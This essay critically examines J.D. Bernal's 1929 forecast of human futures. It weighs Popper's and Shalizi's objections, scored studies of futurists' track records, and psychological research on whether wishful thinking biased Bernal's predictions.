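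Professional futurology grew quickly in the 1960s. *Theories of Industrial Society* (1971), a sociology article on the revival of historicism, used Popper's argument against futurology. In a note, the article observes that Popper's critics had challenged his general view of science without making historical prediction any more secure.

### Bernal's advance reply

Cosma Shalizi, an American statistician who had put Bernal's book online by the end of 1994, is among those who think Popper settled the matter. In *Prophecy*, a page of notes and reading, he calls futurology "bunk" and refers the reader to Popper. In *Uncle Freeman's Stories* (1998), a review of a later book by Dyson, he argues that we want forecasters to tell us the effects of future discoveries, but we cannot know what a discovery contains until someone makes it. Shalizi still values the forecasts for the fiction they inspired.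 In *In the Future*, he cites the novelist John Brunner, who credited Haldane, Russell and Bernal with inspiring two generations of science-fiction writers, including himself.

Bernal anticipated this objection and replied that heeding it would mean giving up prediction. This defence is weak because he describes only what we would lose if the objection were right, and Shalizi is quite willing to give up prediction. Bernal needs to show that a forecast without the unimagined discoveries is still worth having.

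Whether Bernal's forecast can reach past discoveries not yet made depends partly on how often discoveries big enough to stop his scheme occur. Suppose that the scheme needs a thousand years, and that such discoveries come at random, once a century on average. The chance of getting through without one would be about 1 in 22,000. For an even chance, they would have to come only about once in 1,400 years, even if everything else in the scheme were certain. These numbers are only illustrations, and they may understate the scheme's chances, because a major discovery need not stop it. Nuclear fission and the double helix were both discovered within twenty-five years of his book, and people could still, in principle, build his globes. But nobody can count the discoveries that would stop the scheme, so nobody can say that Bernal's estimate allows for them properly.

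Bernal's claims about what is possible are much safer than predictions, though not completely safe. Nothing in Popper's argument prevents a physicist from showing that a vehicle can reach escape speed, or that wood can hold up a very tall tree on a comet. Future discoveries rarely rule out such possibilities, but they may reveal obstacles. Astronauts, for instance, lose bone and muscle in weightlessness, which would be a serious problem in the open centre of Bernal's globe. Shalizi makes a similar but more general point, that even someone who could calculate perfectly from the laws of physics could never establish by observation that the known laws were complete.

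A claim that something is possible is also much weaker than a claim that it will happen. People could have done many things that they never did, and an engineer who shows that a colony would work has not shown that anyone will pay for it. The part of Bernal's forecast that survives Popper's argument is the claim that his scheme is possible. Bernal thought this was not enough, and he says in his last chapter that the scheme is "more than a bare possibility".

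### Scored forecasts

To find out how often long-range forecasts fail in practice, somebody has to collect old predictions and score them, since the failure rate can't be worked out from Popper's argument. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to do this for Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Karnofsky concluded that their record seems fine. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he explains that he wanted people who had thought seriously about the future and had made predictions comparable to forecasts of advances in AI, but who were not famous just because they had been right.

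The work took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the predictions. The scorers gave two points for a clearly right prediction, one for an ambiguous case or a near miss, and none for a clearly wrong prediction. They could not sensibly use the Brier score because writers seldom attach probabilities to their predictions.

Jonny Spicer, of the forecasting group Sage, later tried to have language models do part of the job. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, which he announced in January 2025, he tested this on one newspaper article by Asimov, in which Arb had found 14 predictions and the model found 15. Ten predictions matched, and seven of those received the same score. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be from about 35 to 93 per cent. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is not entirely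 independent. He notes that the whole approach is open to dispute and refers readers to Dan Luu, who has scored futurists himself.

Neither study included Bernal. He would be an awkward choice by Karnofsky's standard, since people still read him largely because some of his predictions came true. A fairer test would be to score all 110 volumes of To-Day and To-Morrow and see where Bernal's ranked.

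Scoring forecasts this way would still miss part of Popper's point, because it counts only the predictions a writer made. A forecaster in 1960 who made ten correct predictions about the year 2000 but didn't mention the internet would get full marks, although a reader who relied on the forecast would have been badly unprepared. A good score therefore shows that some developments can be foreseen several decades ahead, but not that the forecaster foresaw the most important ones. Fifty years is also short compared with the period Bernal tried to forecast.

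### Tools and bodies

Shalizi has another objection, which would hold even if no one ever made an unimagined discovery. He thinks Bernal and Dyson both misunderstand human evolution, because "our tools evolve so that we don't have to". A tool has to fit both the world and its user, and as long as designers can keep improving the tool, the user has no very compelling reason to change. Shalizi also doubts that anyone could refit the human brain for shared memory and consciousness, and sees no reason to think these would work better than the ordinary kind.

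Bernal answers this in his chapter on the Flesh. He thinks that people have altered their surroundings much more than themselves, and that as machines become more complicated, they will require more than unaided senses, limbs and brains can give. At some point better tools no longer help, because the body is the limit.

The evidence so far favors Shalizi. Pilots fly aircraft from another continent with screens and hand controls, and surgeons operate through robotic arms, all without altering their bodies. When a task has been too much for the human brain, people have usually built a computer to do it rather than change the brain. This record doesn't prove that better tools will always be enough, and by Shalizi's own first argument he can't know that they will. But Bernal needed to name a task that people would badly want to do and couldn't do with a better tool, and he didn't name one for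 most of the changes he describes.

Staying alive is the exception, because it is a reason to change the body that no improvement in tools would remove. A telescope does not make an astronomer live longer, and the physiologist in Bernal's fable would die if he kept his body.

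## Whether Bernal kept his own wishes out of the forecast

Bernal's rules require a forecaster to set aside his own preferences about the future. Readers have doubted since 1929 that Bernal managed this, and most of the evidence is in his last three chapters, where he discusses human desires and who will run the world.

### Scientists in charge

In the last chapter, Bernal assumes there will one day be plenty for everyone. It may take centuries, but it "must come gradually and surely". He then asks what people will live for. He thinks most may be happy to enjoy their bodies, the arts and their religions while scientists run the machine that feeds them. Scientific institutions will start as advisers. As people become more rational, advice will count for more and force for less, until the advisers hold the real power. Discoveries in psychology and physiology will let them keep everyone else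 in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom".

Russell had feared this kind of power in the hands of existing governments. Bernal replies that such a state would be unstable, because its rulers would grow less efficient and the clever people they shut out would overthrow them. Scientists could hold on to power only if they kept extending their control over nature; otherwise they would decay into an ordinary aristocracy. Bernal thus sets a condition on rule by his own profession, but he records no objection to the docility.

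Bernal considers it "very probable" that the world would first have to pass through complete proletarian dictatorship, since an ordinary capitalist state would hardly let a scientific corporation grow so rich and powerful. In a Soviet state safe from capitalist attack, he writes, "the scientific institutions would in fact gradually become the government", though a few pages earlier he had said that scientific bodies would probably never be more than advisory. The scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of humanity, would then alter their bodies and move into space. The other nine-tenths might keep the Earth, which would become a "human zoo" so well managed that they never noticed. Bernal calls this split di-morphism. If the two kinds could not share one world, the better organized would have to reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence.

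Bernal, a scientist who was becoming a Marxist, predicted that scientists would govern and that they would come to do so through a Soviet state. Rose and Rose find a "continuing, unshakeable optimism" in his writing from 1929 to 1964 about what science could do once it was free of capitalism. They also say that history tested his thesis that capitalism was incompatible with the development of science, and "found [it] wanting", because science grew in every advanced capitalist country after 1945. The narrower claim he made in 1929 has not held up either. Companies in capitalist countries now build reusable rockets and brain implants, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without scientists ever governing it.

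Bernal's errors leaned towards what he hoped for, which is only slight evidence that his wishes influenced his forecast. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a review of experiments on wishful thinking, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) warn that people can expect what they want for reasons other than wanting it. In the 1932 American presidential election, 93 per cent of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that Roosevelt would win, and 73 per cent of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Wishful thinking might explain this, but what people know about a candidate may also shape both their preference and their prediction, or they may come to prefer the candidate they expect to win. Likewise, someone persuaded by Marx's theory of history would expect a workers' state whether or not he wanted one.

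Bernal's wording is better evidence. He says one could describe the split as "the humanity that counts" changing all together and leaving behind those "too stupid or too stubborn to change". He presents this as one possible point of view, but he gives none from which the people left behind were right to refuse. In the previous chapter, he expects that people will by then "have discovered that happiness is not an end of life". Whether happiness is an end of life is a question of value, but by writing "discovered", Bernal treats one answer as a fact.

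### "His own grim handiwork"

On 21 December 1929, New Zealand's *Taranaki Daily News* printed a review titled *The Man of the Future*, now online at Papers Past. The reviewer asks whether the scientist, as a man, wants the future he predicts. The reviewer says that Bernal admits his picture is somewhat repulsive, and that he resolves the difficulty only by assuming that future people will have "an increasing power to desire his own grim handiwork".

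Bernal assumes that people's desires will change as they do. He concedes that his scheme must look like "a very pointless occupation" from the present, and answers that an educated Athenian would probably not have thought modern civilization a worthy result of his efforts either. People seek the near future they want, and getting it changes them: "becoming different we desire something new". This is a reasonable claim about history, but it can excuse any forecast, because the forecaster can always say that the inhabitants of a horrible future will like it.

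To answer the reviewer, Bernal needed to show that every step would attract people who had not yet changed. He partly does this. The physiologist in his fable gives up his body because he would otherwise die. To explain why people would join their minds, Bernal cites the sexual impulse, which he describes as always trying to break out of the isolation of the self. Both desires exist now, as Lyell's principle requires, though people can satisfy the second without surgery.

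### The evidence that he tried

Bernal says that readers may have felt distaste at the changes to the body, and adds, "I have felt it myself in imagining them." This makes it less likely that the forecast is simple wish-fulfilment, although a person can dislike an operation and still want the result.

Bernal also carefully considers futures in which his scheme fails. In one, people are content. Following Freud, he supposes that science and art draw their energy from desires that people have failed to satisfy more directly. If psychologists learned how to satisfy those desires, humanity might settle down to eating, love-making, dancing and singing, and never do any more science.

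Bernal also considers that people might revolt against machines. In his account, each technical change gives more power to the people who bring it about, but the faster the changes come, the less everyone else can adapt and the more violently they react. The mechanizers have won every time so far. They would lose if hostility ever grew faster than their power, and he thinks this may be closer than people suppose. Given such uncertainty, he says, each person must follow his own desires and accept that his opponent "may be as right as himself".

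Bernal raises serious objections to di-morphism too. Scientists, he says, depend on the outside world for money, technicians and routine workers. They also need more first-rate minds than a closed caste could supply, so they must keep recruiting from the whole population. Apart from their work they are like everybody else, and nobody would be more shocked than they would at the idea of abandoning mankind. Bernal thinks di-morphism is impossible as long as they feel that way.

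The historian McCray writes that between the humanizers and the mechanizers, Bernal "optimistically sided with the latter". Bernal never says so outright, but McCray's reading fits how Bernal dismisses the alternatives. He says that the obstacles to a split will weaken with time because scientists will control large funds of their own and schools will teach everyone to value science above morals or politics, both of which a scientist might well hope for. He sets aside the contented future in half a sentence, to consider only "those alternatives that lead to development".

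His choice between contentment and creativity is weaker still. Bernal thinks that a better psychology might let people both satisfy their desires and do creative work, and that this would make the progress he has outlined "not only possible but almost necessary". He prefers this outcome because it agrees better with recent Freudian theory. Yet he begins the same chapter by saying that psychology is hardly in a better state than physics was in Aristotle's time, and a science that undeveloped is no basis for calling any outcome almost necessary. If Bernal's wishes entered the forecast anywhere, they most likely did so here.

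### Experiments on wishing

Desirability bias is the tendency to think an outcome more likely because one wants it. To demonstrate it, an experimenter has to change what people want without changing the evidence. Krizan and Windschitl describe how the psychologist Marks did this with children in 1951. The children drew from packs of cards, knowing what share of each pack were picture cards. Drawing a picture card won a point in some packs and lost one in others. When only one card in ten was a picture, nearly half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Undergraduates who played the same game in 1953 showed a much smaller effect. Across all the packs, 61 per cent expected the marked card when it won points and 48 per cent when it lost them.

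Krizan and Windschitl then combined 12 samples of adults, 841 people in all. The odds that someone would predict an outcome were 2.26 times as high if they wanted it. If half of them would predict a card they didn't want, about 69 per cent would predict it when they did. But when experimenters asked how likely the card was, or how confident people felt, the effect disappeared. In nine samples with 286 people, the average difference was a hundredth of a standard deviation. In more natural settings, the difference was a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small.

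Wishes seem to influence which outcome people predict more than the odds they give it. Bernal gave odds only once, for the scheme as a whole. Most of his book consists of statements about what will happen, the kind of judgement that wishes seem to affect more.

Card games give people only known odds to weigh, but Windschitl, Miller and colleagues gave them evidence to judge in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They put students on a blue or a yellow team and raced pairs of toy cars down a ramp, where one car often looked faster. In another game, the winner was the robot whose grid had more squares of a certain colour. Players saw the two robots' grids for four seconds, and anyone whose robot lost had to find a spelling mistake before going on. Over six studies, wanting one side to win shifted predictions by 1.11 standard deviations, a large effect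 by psychologists' usual standards.

The players did use the evidence, but their wishes influenced them more when the evidence was nearly balanced. The researchers think this is because people assess evidence fairly well but guess in their own favour when a prediction feels like a guess. Bernal gave his scheme an even chance, and at those odds a wish could most easily decide which future he wrote the book about.

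None of this confirms Bernal's claim that wishes distort the near future most. The cars finished within moments, and nobody compared those predictions with predictions about a distant century. One can argue either way from the experiments. People care less about the year 5000, so they should have weaker wishes about it. But they also know much less about it, so the wishes they do have could affect their predictions more. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain themselves when they expect someone to check a prediction, and nobody now alive will check one for the year 5000. But this effect is uncertain too. In the games of chance, the odds ratio was 2.09 when people were urged or paid to be accurate and 2.31 when they were not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

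In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions about the future anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six of these surveys. Participants gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to those they didn't want. The bias shrank from round to round but did not always go away, and the researchers warn that it may do the most harm when all the experts want the same thing. Bernal forecast alone, but many of the scientists he could have consulted would have shared his hopes for science.

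By contrast, Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues (2022), in *Probability and desirability of future developments*, found that developments with more votes for being desirable did not receive earlier dates, a result they call surprising. Their data came from a large Delphi survey that helped prepare the European Union's research programme. Testing Bernal's claim properly would require sorting forecasts by how far ahead they reach and checking whether the gap between wanted and unwanted outcomes narrows with distance.

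Dread can distort a forecast too, as Bernal implied. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* describes an experiment in which people estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter, picking fruit at random, would pick a bad apple. They gave higher estimates when the bad apples were deadly than when they were only sour. The EU Institute for Security Studies blames both hope and fear for failed forecasts in its review *What we got wrong*. It cites a 2012 report's claim that the spread of human rights ideals was "gradually delegitimising the use of force". That report looked only to 2030. Reviewers can find plenty of wishful forecasts at that range, but they can't yet identify the ones about distant centuries because it is too early to check them.

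### Forecasting what people will want

Forecasting desire would be difficult even for a forecaster with no wishes of his own. Bernal says that all the changes he predicts must start from some human motive, so he can't work out the future of fate without forecasting desire. Since he could not learn from psychology what people would come to want, he considers only how psychological forces might prevent or slow the changes in his earlier chapters. In effect, he assumes that people will want those changes.

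Desires get harder to predict with every step, because people act on what they want now, the result changes them, and then they want something else. To predict the tenth step, a forecaster has to get nine changes of desire right. Bernal thinks that once surgeons begin to alter the body, even they will be unable to predict the effect on the mind, which might wreck the whole organism or greatly improve it. He says the psychology of a completely mechanized being "must remain a mystery". Yet he expects humanity's descendants to spread through space and give much of their time to research. By his own account he could not know that they would want to do either, and he had chosen research himself.

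Dyson relies on unchanging human qualities to beat the Devil, whereas Bernal relies on applied psychology. If Dyson is right, a forecaster can learn about space settlers from the history of the Plymouth colony, but if Bernal is right, that history will stop being a useful guide as soon as psychologists learn to change what people want. In the lecture, which McNeil republished, Dyson says that we shall preserve these qualities "if we are wise", so he is also partly giving advice.

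Dyson also speaks of measures that Bernal "prescribed" and of his "proposals" for remaking humanity, as if the book were a plan. Bernal invites this reading by calling his scheme a "program of human development". Since the 1960s, technology forecasters have distinguished between exploratory forecasts, which start from the present and describe what may follow, and normative ones, which start from a chosen goal and work back to the steps needed to reach it. Bernal sets out to write the exploratory kind. By the last chapter, though, he says that a split would "save the struggle and difficulty" of changing everyone, and that space offers "a very convenient solution" if the two kinds of people can't live together. These are reasons to choose a split, but they are reasons to expect one only if the people in charge will think the same way.

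It would have helped if Bernal had stated his preference. As Schmalz et al. explain, the organizers of a Delphi survey can ask separately how probable and how desirable a development is. Bernal says how probable his scheme is but never plainly says how desirable he finds it.

### A function of our own action

Bernal writes that people are starting to see the consequences of what they do, and so to perceive the future "as a function of our own action". He ends the book by asking whether they will turn away from a future that offends their earliest desires, or whether recognizing their new powers will turn those desires towards serving a future that they "will have to bring about".

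The two halves of this claim are hard to reconcile. If the future depends on what people do, they can refuse the scheme and get a different future, but if they "will have to" bring it about, they have nothing to decide. The *Taranaki Daily News* reviewer had much the same difficulty, and asked whether man is master of his fate if we do not want this future.

People also react to forecasts. EUISS lists warnings that did not come true because people acted on them. Technicians repaired the date systems that would have crashed computers on 1 January 2000, and a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, agreed in 1987, halted the depletion of the ozone layer. The forecasters had described the forces at work correctly, but people believed them and did not want the result. If enough readers had taken Bernal's human zoo seriously, they might have made it less likely.

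Whether a forecaster can separate the future of desire from the future of fate depends on how much he can affect the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl point out that the rule against letting desires influence expectations applies only to outcomes a person can't control. A runner who wants to win will train harder, so she is right to rate her chances higher, but a spectator who wants her to win has no reason to do the same, because his wish doesn't affect the race. Bernal was writing about the next thousand years, which he could barely affect, so his own rule applied to him in full.

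A forecast of humanity's future cannot leave out what people want and will work for, because their efforts help determine what happens. If people acted together on a shared forecast, the future of desire and the future of fate would move closer together, as Bernal hoped in his first chapter. They would still differ because, as he writes there, "the actual change is so rarely the desired change".
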